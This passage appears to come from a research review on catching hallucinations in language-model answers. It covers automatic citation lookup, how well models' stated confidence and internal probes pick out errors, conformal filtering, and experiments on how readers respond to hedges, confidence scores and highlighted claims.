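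Twelve of the 40 answers contained hallucinations. The rate was 40 percent for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13 percent for NotebookLM. The published averages imply about 36 hallucinations. Hagar and colleagues tried to sort them with an existing scheme that has categories for errors such as wrong numbers and wrong times, but almost all ended up under "miscellaneous". Several were made-up quotations, and one was a wrongly expanded acronym. Most of the rest fell into two patterns.

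The model made unsupported statements about a document's purpose or readers, for example that an article was "written for a general audience". It also presented opinion as fact, as when it turned a senator's view at a hearing into a plain statement about TikTok's dangers. Hagar and colleagues conclude that facts and names are likely to be accurate in this kind of work, and that journalists should check interpretation and attribution more closely.

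This is the best evidence against relying on a flagger that looks for names and numbers. A sentence about an article's intended readers may contain neither. The flagger would mark the sentence about TikTok because it contains a name, but it would also mark nearly every other sentence in the answer. The name is correct, and the error is the omission of "according to the senator", which a flagger can't mark because the words are missing. A reader who searches the web to check the flagged sentence will find many people saying the same thing about TikTok, which makes the sentence look confirmed.

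The test covered one subject, and one person labelled all the answers. With only 40 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 45 percent. The test also counted statements as errors if the documents didn't support them, and some of those may be true. For example, an article in a national newspaper was probably written for a general audience, and little harm follows if it wasn't. Other errors were more serious, such as ChatGPT's description of the proposed ban as a response in kind to Chinese policy, a claim that doesn't appear in the document it cited.

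Omissions are even harder to flag, because the answer has no false sentence to mark. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, asked scientists to judge a model's answers about papers they had written. One question was how a team had tested an array of microphones before using it. The model's answer was that only 8 of the 185 microphones had needed replacing. The scientist called this accurate but incomplete, because it left out the main test, where the team had learned most of its lessons. A simple flagger would have had the reader check the figures 8 and 185, which were both correct.

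The resulting schema lists 20 kinds of error in seven categories, including invented citations, invented technical terms and failures to combine several papers correctly. When ten more scientists used it, it appeared to help them notice subtle hallucinations and citation errors they had missed. They could do this because they knew the papers. Most readers ask a model about documents they haven't read, so they can't notice what is missing.

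The newsroom test is consistent with the citation studies because the models were doing different tasks. A tool could change its flags to suit the task. When a model writes from memory, it makes sense to mark citations and dates. When it summarises documents, the tool could mark quotations, which a text search can check, and statements about what a source means or intends. It could also check who made each claim. However, a tool that marked every interpretation might flag most of a long report, which would bring its lift close to 1.

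### Turning a citation flag into a lookup

Citations have one great advantage over other flagged claims: a program can often do the checking. CiteCheck, which Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) describe in *CITECHECK*, works in five steps:

1. **Reading the citation.** The program splits it into title, authors, year, link and any identification numbers. A language model helps if the format is unusual.
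2. **Searching.** It looks for the title in the databases CrossRef, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. If none has a close match, it searches the web.
3. **Comparing.** A language model receives the citation and the best match and scores their agreement from 0 to 10. It judges the two records against each other and doesn't rely on its memory of the work.
4. **Labelling.** A score of 7.25 or more means the citation is correct, a score from 1.25 up to 7.25 means a real work with wrong details, and anything lower means an invented work.
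5. **Reviewing.** If a link leads to a real work with a very different title, a second call to the model reconsiders the label. This catches invented citations that borrow a working link.

In April 2026, CiteCheck correctly labeled 88.9 percent of 792 test citations, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to make the comparisons. The same model alone scored 70 percent without a search and 82 percent with its own web search. CiteCheck's F1 was 0.98 for invented works, 0.82 for wrong details and 0.86 for correct citations, so nearly all of its mistakes were about details.

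Citations in real AI-written text may be harder to check than those in the test. The test began with 982 genuine physics references, most of them on a free preprint site where they are easy to find. GPT-4o-mini then altered about two-thirds of them. Its instructions for inventing a work required at least one made-up name in the title, such as "HelioTrace Method", but models often invent more ordinary titles.

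Khajavi and colleagues don't report how often CiteCheck rejected a correct citation. An F1 of 0.86 means that it recognised at least 76 percent of the correct ones, so its false-alarm rate was at most 24 percent. Xu and colleagues give more direct evidence about their own checker, and it depends heavily on the text:

| Text checked | Warnings checked by hand | Confirmed as invalid | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
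| Citations written by models | 400 | 392 | 98% |
| Citations in published papers | 2,530 | 739 | 29% |

Fewer than one in a thousand of the 2.2 million citations in the published papers caused a false alarm, but invalid citations were even rarer. Of the false alarms, 1,301 were real works that the search missed and 490 were websites or other non-academic sources. A tool should therefore display "no matching work found" and leave open whether the work is invented.

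The checker may also have missed errors. Xu and colleagues found no invalid citations in a sample of 400 that it had passed, but a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to about 0.75 percent, which would mean more than 16,000 invalid citations among 2.2 million.

For web links, the lookup can be simpler still. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line tool that visits a link and, if the page is missing, searches the Wayback Machine. They let three models use it to correct their own answers. Before correction, between 5 and 16 percent of the models' links were dead. Afterwards, the tool classed between 0.4 and 1.8 percent as probably hallucinated. It couldn't classify another 10 to 20 percent, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block programs, but nearly nine in ten of those sampled were real. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the tool but kept proposing rejected links.

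A successful lookup shows only that the work exists. It is much harder for a program to check whether the work supports the claim. In a 2025 competition called SciHal, systems had to decide whether a scientific reference supported a claim, contradicted it or left it open. *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection* (Schopf, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system, which had an F1 of only 0.60. GPT-4o scored 0.43. The organisers had filled the test with cases on which an expert and a language model first disagreed, and some of the labels were inconsistent, so these scores are probably lower than they would be on ordinary claims. They are still far below CiteCheck's 0.98 for spotting invented works.

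### What each check costs

Looking up a citation is quick when the work exists. CiteCheck's searches took an average of 8.7 seconds, not counting the language model's comparison. Correct citations took 6.3 seconds, while invented ones took 13.0 because the program had to search every database before stopping.

Sixteen research assistants needed about a month to check 2,530 citations from published papers that a program had flagged because it couldn't find them. They checked each one at least twice. If they worked full time, that is about an hour per citation. Most citations would take far less time, since these were the hard cases.

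Checking a figure starts with the same lookup, but the reader then has to open the work, find the number and confirm that it measures what the text says it does. A 34 percent fall among patients who read every message is different from a 34 percent fall among all patients. If the figure has no citation, the reader must first find a source that reports it.

Interpretations usually take the longest to check, because the relevant passage could be anywhere in the document or missing from it. Someone has to read an entire court filing to show that it never calls the TikTok ban a response to Chinese policy. Hagar and colleagues recommend asking whether the document makes the argument or only mentions the topic, who made the claim, and whether the text supports the model's description of it. A keyword search can't answer these questions reliably.

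In the hospital paragraph, replacing the two-minute check that the article exists with a nine-second automatic lookup raises the check's priority from 6 to 80. Even if the chance of error were only 1 percent, the priority would be 13, still above the 9.6 for the 34 percent figure. It makes sense to look up every citation automatically, whatever its lift, and to save the reader's time for figures and interpretations.

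## Tests of how well models' confidence picks out their errors

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. How well this works depends on the model and how hard the questions are, and it works badly for small models on hard questions.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, gave five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters ten-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam-style test. The models answered 16 to 29 percent correctly, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Gemma 3 4B was right 16 percent of the time and averaged about 94 percent stated confidence. Stated confidence was also 25 to 60 points above the probability the models gave to their chosen answers. On easier tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic, stated confidence was usually about as well calibrated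 as those probabilities.

Sometimes a model gave no usable confidence score. With one prompt wording, Mistral 7B gave one for fewer than 5 percent of the items in three of the five tasks.

These results concern calibration and don't show how well the models' confidence ranked their errors.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* found low AUC in larger models. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 235B answered multiple-choice questions from SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, then rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know". The earlier prompts hadn't mentioned this choice.

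The model's stated confidence predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUC between 0.51 and 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the probability of the chosen option. Stated confidence was much better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer, with an AUC typically about 0.20 higher than for correctness. For the option probabilities, the two AUCs typically differed by only 0.02.

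This pattern could arise if a model simply withholds every answer below some level of confidence. Its confidence would then predict well which answers it withholds, even if that confidence were only a noisy estimate of the truth. The study therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but it predicted correctness hardly better than chance. In four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, stated confidence also tracked whether the model would stand by its answer more closely than whether the answer was correct. A reader who sees "95 percent" next to a claim therefore learns more about whether the model would stick to the claim than about whether it is true.

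### Better results on trivia questions

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found much better results with newer models on easier questions. DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 99 trivia questions and stated their confidence in the same reply. The AUC of their stated confidence was 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Claude. Both models got more than 90 percent of the questions right, so these figures are based on only nine errors for DeepSeek and eight for Claude.

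Agreement between the original answer and three repeat answers was a weaker signal, with AUCs of 0.77 and 0.79. All three repeats matched the original for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight, so checking for agreement would have missed these errors.

The scores also depended on how the confidence question was worded. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked about confidence in equivalent ways, for example by asking for the chance that the answer was wrong. The change in wording alone moved between 4 and 9 percent of answers across an 80 percent cut-off. A tool that flagged everything below 80 percent would therefore change some of its flags if its developer reworded the prompt.

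Grading mistakes can make a model look overconfident. An automatic comparison marked several correct answers as wrong, including "James Hazell" when the answer key had "Hazell". Correcting these grades raised measured accuracy by three or four points and made calibration look substantially better. The same problem could affect larger studies whose authors haven't inspected every error.

Short answers are also easier to score than the many claims in a longer text. DeepSeek Flash wrote five claims about each of 20 people and gave its confidence in each claim. Wikipedia articles were enough to judge 88 of the 100 claims, and five of those were false. Average confidence was 92 percent for the true claims and 83 percent for the false ones, and the AUC was 0.88. One false claim had a confidence of at least 90 percent. Five errors are too few to show how well the model's confidence would pick out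 errors in biographies in general.

### Calibration and ranking in models from 2026

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the more capable models, was still overconfident in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents. It stated about 98 percent confidence on average but was right about 82 percent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and slightly overconfident when it was buried.

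When the evidence was buried, GPT-5.6 Sol gave five answers a confidence between 60 and 89 percent, and four of them were wrong. It gave another 118 answers a confidence of at least 90 percent, and 22 of those were wrong. Checking only the five less confident answers would find errors at 3.8 times the rate of checking all 123 (a lift of 3.8), but it would find only 4 of the 26 errors.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some of these asked for a particular word in a well-known book or the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The researchers used the Brier score, where lower is better:

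Brier score = average of (stated confidence − result)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Guessing among four options with 25 percent confidence gives an expected score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models scored worse than guessing. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee useful confidence. The Brier score also depends on accuracy and ranking, so it can't show by itself whether a model's confidence picks out its errors.

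*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports calibration and AUC separately. To calculate expected calibration error, it groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The table gives the lowest and highest results for stated confidence across three sets of tests.

| Model | Calibration error, in points | AUC |
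|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.7 to 39.1 | 0.62 to 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.6 to 22.2 | 0.66 to 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 8.7 to 31.6 | 0.67 to 0.81 |
| A Claude 4.6 model | 2.5 to 7.5 | 0.67 to 0.85 |

The Claude model was far better calibrated than the others but only slightly better at ranking its errors, so a reader choosing what to check would gain little from its better calibration. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found a similar pattern within one model, GPT-4.1, which made 554 placements in a task that involved images. Its probabilities averaged 44 points above its accuracy. Rescaling them removed almost all of this overconfidence, but the AUC barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.62.

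Models can also estimate their chances before they attempt a problem. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling. It then gave each a probability of success and tried to settle the 87 that remained after an audit. Its probabilities ranked the conjectures it settled above those it didn't with an AUC of 0.71. Leaving out problems with low estimates probably made the ranking harder. Forecasting whether a proof will succeed is also different from scoring a claim that has already been written.

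### Training models to rate their own statements

According to Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Tian and colleagues showed in 2023 that the stated confidence of models trained with human feedback could be better calibrated than their generation probabilities. Simply asking models for a number still produced confidence scores that were too high, so later researchers tried to train models to give better ones.

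Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B, a small model, to state confidence that matched how often it answered a question correctly. Before training, the model gave almost all its answers near-maximum confidence, and its AUC was 0.55. To set the training targets, Cacioli had it answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The target confidence for each question ranged from 5 percent if none of the answers were correct to 95 percent if all ten were.

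The preregistered plan used only questions for which the most common of the ten answers was correct. This removed nearly all the low-confidence examples, so the model learned to output a confidence of 95 percent. Its AUC fell to 0.51 and its accuracy by almost 8 points.

Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions, and the AUC rose to 0.77. A control with shuffled confidence targets scored 0.50, so practice with the format alone didn't explain the gain. The trained model rated its confidence in almost every answer at either 5 or 95 percent. It was right on 22 percent of the answers it rated at 5 percent and 77 percent of those it rated at 95 percent. Checking only the answers rated at 5 percent would mean checking half of the answers and finding about three-quarters of the errors, a lift of about 1.5. Accuracy still fell by 7.5 points, and the training wasn't part of the registered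 plan, so the result needs to be replicated.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVEC*, trained models to add a score from 0 to 10 after every sentence of a longer answer. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that meet a goal. In one version, the main part of the reward depends on the confidence c, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and on a factuality score f from an automatic checker:

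f × ln(c) + (1 − f) × ln(1 − c)

A true sentence with a confidence of 0.9 scores −0.11, while a false one scores −2.30. Lowering the confidence on the false sentence to 0.5 improves its score to −0.69. The model can therefore raise its score by giving false sentences low confidence, even if it keeps writing them.

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B rating fixed texts. The trained version here learned from pairs of good and bad ratings. The LUQ method compares repeated answers. The correlation measures how well the order of the confidence scores matches that of the factuality scores, with 1 as a perfect match.

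| Test | Measure | Untrained stated confidence | LUQ | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildHallucinations | Brier score | 0.203 | 0.145 | 0.060 |
| | Correlation | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Biographies | Brier score | 0.212 | 0.200 | 0.090 |
| | Correlation | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| PopQA | Brier score | 0.188 | 0.167 | 0.096 |
| | Correlation | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The training questions came from WildHallucinations, so the other two tests show that the skill transferred to new questions. Training greatly improved the model's stated confidence, but it ranked sentences only about as well as comparing repeated answers did. It was, however, about 20 times faster than LUQ. Combining the two methods raised the correlation by about 0.05 on average, which suggests that they miss somewhat different errors. The study covered only models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, and users of a commercial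 model can't train it this way unless its provider allows it.

### Generation probability for a single claim

Claim Conditioned Probability (CCP) is the method that Fadeeva and colleagues designed to remove irrelevant doubt from generation probabilities. For each word, their program takes the model's most likely alternatives and substitutes them one at a time. A second model then decides whether the new text has the same meaning as the original, contradicts it, or makes a different kind of claim. The program ignores the different kinds of claim and calculates:

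CCP = probability of words with the same meaning ÷ probability of words with the same or a contradictory meaning

Suppose the model writing the hospital paragraph has just written "found that such messages". For the next word, it gives "cut", "reduced" and "reached" a probability of 0.3 each and "increased" 0.1, and it writes "cut". "Reduced" has the same meaning as "cut" and "increased" contradicts it, while "reached" would begin a different claim, about who received the messages. The CCP therefore leaves out "reached" and divides the combined probability of "cut" and "reduced" (0.6) by that of "cut", "reduced" and "increased" (0.7). The result is 0.86, although the probability of "cut" alone was only 0.3.

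To score a whole claim, the program multiplies the CCP values of its words and subtracts the product from 1. Words such as "the" and "of" count as 1, so they add no uncertainty. Longer claims still tend to get higher uncertainty scores. Four words with a CCP of 0.95 give an uncertainty of 19 percent, and ten such words give 40 percent.

In tests on biographies by seven models in four languages, CCP detected false claims better than plain probability, two other probability measures, and asking the model whether the claim was true. In a human evaluation, it was competitive with a tool that checks facts against an outside source. Like semantic entropy, though, CCP can't detect a falsehood the model has firmly learned.

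A tool's display of the scores can also hide a warning. A word can belong to several claims, and Fadeeva and colleagues' display leaves it unmarked if any of those claims looks reliable. In the hospital paragraph, the authors' names could lose their highlight if the program rated the claim that the article exists as reliable but the claim about its date as unreliable.

### Conformal filtering and its guarantee

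A score becomes a warning only when someone chooses a cut-off. Conformal filtering, which *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) applied to factual claims, chooses one with a statistical guarantee. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, describe the procedure:

1. Collect answers to a set of calibration questions, split them into claims, and label each claim true or false.
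2. Score every claim with any method, including model confidence.
3. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off that would leave only true claims above it.
4. Put these cut-offs in order and choose one high enough for the desired share of answers.
5. Delete every claim in a new answer that scores at or below the chosen cut-off.

With 99 calibration questions and a target of 90 percent, the program chooses the 90th lowest cut-off. The guarantee is:

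P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 90%

The guarantee covers whole answers, so up to one answer in ten may still contain a false claim. If a tool flagged the low-scoring claims instead of deleting them, the guarantee would cover the unflagged claims.

The guarantee holds even if the score separates true claims from false ones poorly, but the cut-off must then be high, and the filter will delete many true claims. An answer with no claims left counts as entirely true. Chen and colleagues found that strict targets often left answers empty or too thin to be useful.

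The guarantee requires the calibration questions and answers to resemble those the tool will be used on. When the team set the cut-off using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to text by Qwen3-4B, the share of fully true answers could fall below the target, especially on mathematics. Planting plausible false claims in the test answers also broke the guarantee. Adding enough similar claims to the calibration data restored it, but the stricter cut-off left many more answers empty. A company that changed its model or attracted a new kind of user would need to repeat the calibration.

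Many of the scores in these tests came from a scorer that could read a reference text, so they didn't reflect a model's confidence in its own knowledge. Small programs that checked whether the reference supported a claim matched or outperformed large language models asked for a confidence score, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

### Hedging the least confident answers

A developer could also rewrite low-confidence answers to sound less certain. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether this makes errors easier to spot. They ranked answers by generation probability, stated confidence, or the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct. They then rewrote different shares of the answers, starting with the least confident, and asked other language models to judge which answers were right.

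In most tests, the judges did best when all or none of the answers were hedged, and the improvement was usually less than 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hedging only the least confident answers did no better than hedging all of them. If low confidence picked out the errors, the judges should have done best when only some of the answers were hedged.

This is weaker evidence against confidence than a low AUC would be. The judges may have paid little attention to cautious wording, in which case even hedging all the incorrect answers and no others would have helped little. The judges were also programs, and in the team's separate test on mathematics problems, 19 students agreed with them only moderately.

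Marks based on an outside check did help. Zhu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check the individual claims in answers to factual questions and added notes to those it found wrong or couldn't verify. The judges' scores rose by 0.03 to 0.09. Because the notes gave the result of a check, the gain doesn't show that a flag that only marks a claim for checking would work as well.

### Probes that score names, dates and citations

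Obeso and colleagues come closest to directly comparing marking particular kinds of detail with measuring a model's uncertainty. They scored entities, which included people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations. Their probes, which use a model's internal states, separated invented entities from real ones much better than semantic entropy did.

To get labelled examples, the team asked open models for long answers with as many specific details as possible. The questions covered biographies, research topics, medicine and court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the entities, searched the web for each one, and labelled it as supported, not supported, or lacking enough information. The team counted the last two groups as hallucinated, so a true fact that was hard to find online could count as hallucinated. They discarded any label for words that didn't appear in the original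 answer.

The labels were useful but noisy. The planted-error test showed 80.6 percent recall and 15.8 percent false alarms, and a person who checked 50 ordinary labels agreed with 84 percent of them. Some apparent mistakes by probes and rival methods may therefore be mistakes in the labels.

The probe was trained to give a high score to at least one token in each invented entity and a low score to every token in a real one. In "born in 2002", only the final digits may be wrong, so "born" need not get a high score. The simpler, linear probe leaves the language model unchanged. A stronger version, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the model's layers. These additions can make the model's writing worse, but on Llama 3.1 8B a penalty for changing the model's output largely prevented this and hardly affected the probe's AUC.

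The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. LongFact contains general questions that need long answers, and HealthBench contains medical questions that the team didn't use for training. MATH has no entities to score, so the methods rated whole solutions.

| Method | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-free token surprise (perplexity) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
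| Spread of next-token probabilities | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The widely quoted comparison of 0.90 with 0.71 comes from the LongFact column and uses the LoRA probe. If both methods wrongly mark 10 percent of the real entities, the probe finds 72 percent of the invented ones and semantic entropy finds 39 percent. If 20 of 100 entities were invented, the probe would mark about 22, about 14 of them invented, for a lift of about 3.2. Semantic entropy would mark about 16, about 8 of them invented, for a lift of about 2.5.

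Obeso and colleagues' test may have put semantic entropy at a disadvantage. To score an entity, they cut the answer off just before it and had the model continue ten times. Different continuations can make different claims, all of them true, which raises the entropy even when the model isn't uncertain about the original fact. Farquhar and colleagues' own method for long texts avoids some of this problem by generating a question about each claim. Obeso and colleagues also didn't test CCP, which removes the same kind of irrelevant uncertainty.

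The team also tested asking the model directly. After Llama had written an answer, they quoted one of its sentences and asked whether it contained a hallucination. The AUC was between 0.81 and 0.89 for short trivia answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 for long ones. Training the models for this task barely helped. The long-text test used only sentences whose entities were all supported or all hallucinated, so sentences with a mixture might be harder still. These were older open models, and their scores on short trivia answers are weak evidence of how well the method works on long texts.

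A probe can work on text that a different model wrote. When the team ran one model's probe on another model's answers, the AUC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. A developer could therefore use an open model to score text from a commercial one, though this requires running a second model. The result also means that the probe measures more than the writing model's own uncertainty.

The team also used the probe to block answers. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B gave about 21 right answers and 55 wrong ones per 100 questions. Blocking every answer with a high probe score removed most of the errors but also more than half of the correct answers, leaving about 10 right and 9 wrong.

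The results support scoring text by entity. Entities have clear boundaries, a program can score them as the model writes, and the probes worked about equally well on the different types. But some false statements combine real entities in a false relationship. For example, one claim in the data was that the US Senate never ratified something because Senator Henry Jackson opposed it, which could be false even though both the Senate and Jackson are real. The labeller sometimes marked the whole phrase in such cases, but the method isn't designed to find them.

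The study doesn't show that flagging claims by type works better than relying on the model's confidence. Every scored item in the long-text tests was an entity, so a flag that marked all entities would give every item the same score and have an AUC of 0.5. Semantic entropy reached 0.71, and the probe scored higher because it ranked items within the flagged group. A flagger's advantage, if it has one, would come from choosing entities over the other claims in an answer, but Obeso and colleagues didn't score those claims separately.

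## Experiments on what readers do with warnings

A warning prevents harm only if the reader checks the claim and judges it correctly. Researchers usually test this by giving people a model's answers, marking parts of them, and counting how often people still accept the wrong answers. Most of these experiments used marks based on the model's confidence, so they are better evidence about confidence displays than about check-worthiness flags. In many of them, people also rated what they trusted or preferred, and those ratings often didn't match what they did.

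### Hedges, scores and coloured numbers

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that a quick search wouldn't settle. One group had to find the answers alone. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers adapted from real Microsoft Copilot replies. These participants could also follow its links or search the web. Half the AI's answers were wrong. For two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either personal ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but…"). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge.

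| Group | Agreed with the AI | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 81% | 64% | 89% | 33% |
| Impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% | 89% | 40% |
| Personal hedges | 75% | 73% | 90% | 48% |
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% | 78% | 65% |

Only the personal hedge had a statistically significant effect on agreement and overall accuracy. People in that group reported searching the web for 34 percent of the hedged answers and 23 percent of the answers without a hedge. Clicks on the AI's links did not clearly change.

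A random hedge works like a flag with a lift of 1, because it gives no information about which answers are wrong. It still made people more accurate, since half of the answers were wrong and extra caution usually helped. In the group with impersonal hedges, a hedge raised people's accuracy from 33 to 48 percent when the AI was wrong but lowered it from 95 to 83 percent when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same, random hedging would improve overall accuracy only when more than about 43 percent of the answers were wrong, or about 30 percent for personal hedges. The newer models that Meyer and colleagues tested got fewer than 10 percent of trivia questions wrong, so random hedges would probably make their users less accurate overall.

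Villavicencio and colleagues used a similar task with real confidence scores, and accuracy didn't improve. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. Each person saw either no confidence display or one of the team's three.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Right overall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% |
| One score for the answer | 66% | 62% |
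| A score for each step | 67% | 65% |
| Heat map of words | 73% | 65% |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but people who saw the heat map agreed with the answers significantly more often. Agreement rose for both right and wrong answers. For wrong answers, the increase was 6 percentage points in the paper's text and 11 in its table.

Showing people a score for each step reduced checking. People with this display clicked a link on 32 percent of the questions and searched the web on 25 percent, compared with 56 and 34 percent for people without a display. The paper gives different click rates elsewhere, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the display as a substitute for an outside check.

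Poor scores may be one reason for the lack of benefit, since the team deliberately kept the model's typical overconfidence instead of choosing answers with good scores. Checking was also hard. One participant who described verifying the answers carefully by web search still got only half of them right. The heat map used generation probabilities while the other displays used self-reported confidence, so the experiment can't separate the effect of finer detail from that of a different signal.

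Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, found a large benefit from colour-coding measurements by their generation probability, under conditions that favoured the display. They asked 120 people to choose between pairs of cars by comparing cargo space with length, using a search tool built on GPT-3. One group saw measurements in red if their generation probability was 50 percent or lower. A second group also saw the more probable measurements in green, and a control group saw no colours.

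The researchers secretly gave the tool the correct measurements for every query except the first query of the third and final task. That query often returned errors, which the tool usually coloured red. On this task, 26 percent of the control group chose the right car, compared with 53 percent of those who saw only red and 58 percent of those who saw red and green.

The colours worked by prompting people to check. Among people who first asked the tool for the full comparison, 15 of the 31 who saw colours asked a useful follow-up question in the third task. In the second task, where the first answer was usually right, 5 of 24 did. In the control group, 2 of 19 asked a useful follow-up in either task.

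Anyone who asked again received the correct measurements, so checking was far easier than finding and interpreting a medical source. Even so, more than 40 percent of the people who saw colours chose the wrong car. The test therefore indicates how well a confidence display can work when low confidence coincides with the errors and one more question is enough to get the correct answer.

This tool also combined the two kinds of warning. It considered only numbers, as a simple flagger might, and used generation probability to decide which ones to colour red. The experiment had no group that saw every number marked, so it did not measure how much the confidence score added.

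### Marks that predict corrections

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared marks based on the model's own confidence, measured by generation probability, with marks on the parts of a program that people were likely to change. They gave 30 programmers three short Python tasks and flawed code by OpenAI's Codex as a starting point. Each programmer did one task with each kind of mark and one without marks, and had up to ten minutes per task.

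To predict the changes, the team had other programmers correct the same code beforehand, six on each task. The team marked every token that at least four of the six had edited. It then set the cut-off for generation probability so that both methods marked almost the same amount of code, 203 and 205 characters over the three tasks.

| Marks | Average time | Tests passed | Characters added |
|---|---|---|---|
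| None | 9.3 minutes | 38% | 149 |
| Low generation probability | 9.6 minutes | 30% | 122 |
| Likely edits | 8.6 minutes | 50% | 92 |

Programmers finished significantly faster with the edit marks than with the probability marks. The differences in tests passed were not significant, though they were in the same direction on all three tasks. The time limit probably hid part of the effect, because programmers ran out of time on 70 percent of the tasks without edit marks and 44 percent with them.

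The edit marks fell mostly on real mistakes, while the probability marks often fell on correct code, such as the start of a function or the name of a new variable, where the model could have continued in several acceptable ways. The word "humane" was dark red on the heat map of the hospital paragraph for the same reason.

Programmers changed 65 percent of the tokens with an edit mark and 47 percent of the same tokens when unmarked, a difference of 18 points. Probability marks added only 3 points, from 23 to 26 percent. A mark did little to change people's behaviour unless it pointed to something they could see might need fixing.

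The edit marks were close to an answer key, because other people had already corrected the same code. A check-worthiness flagger has no such information and would mark many correct claims. The experiment still shows that it matters what is marked, even when the amount of marking stays the same, and that generation probability can be a poor basis for choosing what to mark.

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a tool closer to a flagger. They asked 18 people, aged 18 to 26, to prepare AI-written background material for a teammate. The texts were biographies, accounts of events and scientific explanations by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Each person worked on two texts and had to check exactly five items in each.

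In one text, every sentence had a label estimating its factual support as low, medium or high. The other text came with U-Lens, which marks single words, sentences, longer passages and connections between statements. It lists the marked items by priority, explains what might be wrong with each, and suggests a way to check it.

U-Lens also uses model signals, so it isn't a pure test of flags against confidence. The team trained a statistical model on 7,059 labelled items to convert generation signals into an estimate of whether a statement was supported. This model produced the sentence labels and most of the U-Lens priorities. To mark connections between statements, a language model checked the text for possible contradictions. Mei and colleagues treat these marks as a reason to look, not as evidence of an error, which makes the marks the closest thing in the tool to flags.

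| Outcome | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on items without an error, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Right verdicts after a check | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate, out of 5 | 2.75 | 3.59 |

About 97 percent of the checks with U-Lens were on items that contained an error, compared with 65 percent with sentence labels. Verdicts did not differ significantly between the two. Even with U-Lens, people reached the wrong verdict on more than a quarter of the items they checked.

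Because both displays used largely the same signals, most of the improvement must have come from how U-Lens presented them. The experiment can't separate the effects of the finer marks, the ranking, the explanations and the suggested actions. The team also left out texts that were almost free of errors, which made it easier to use all five checks well.

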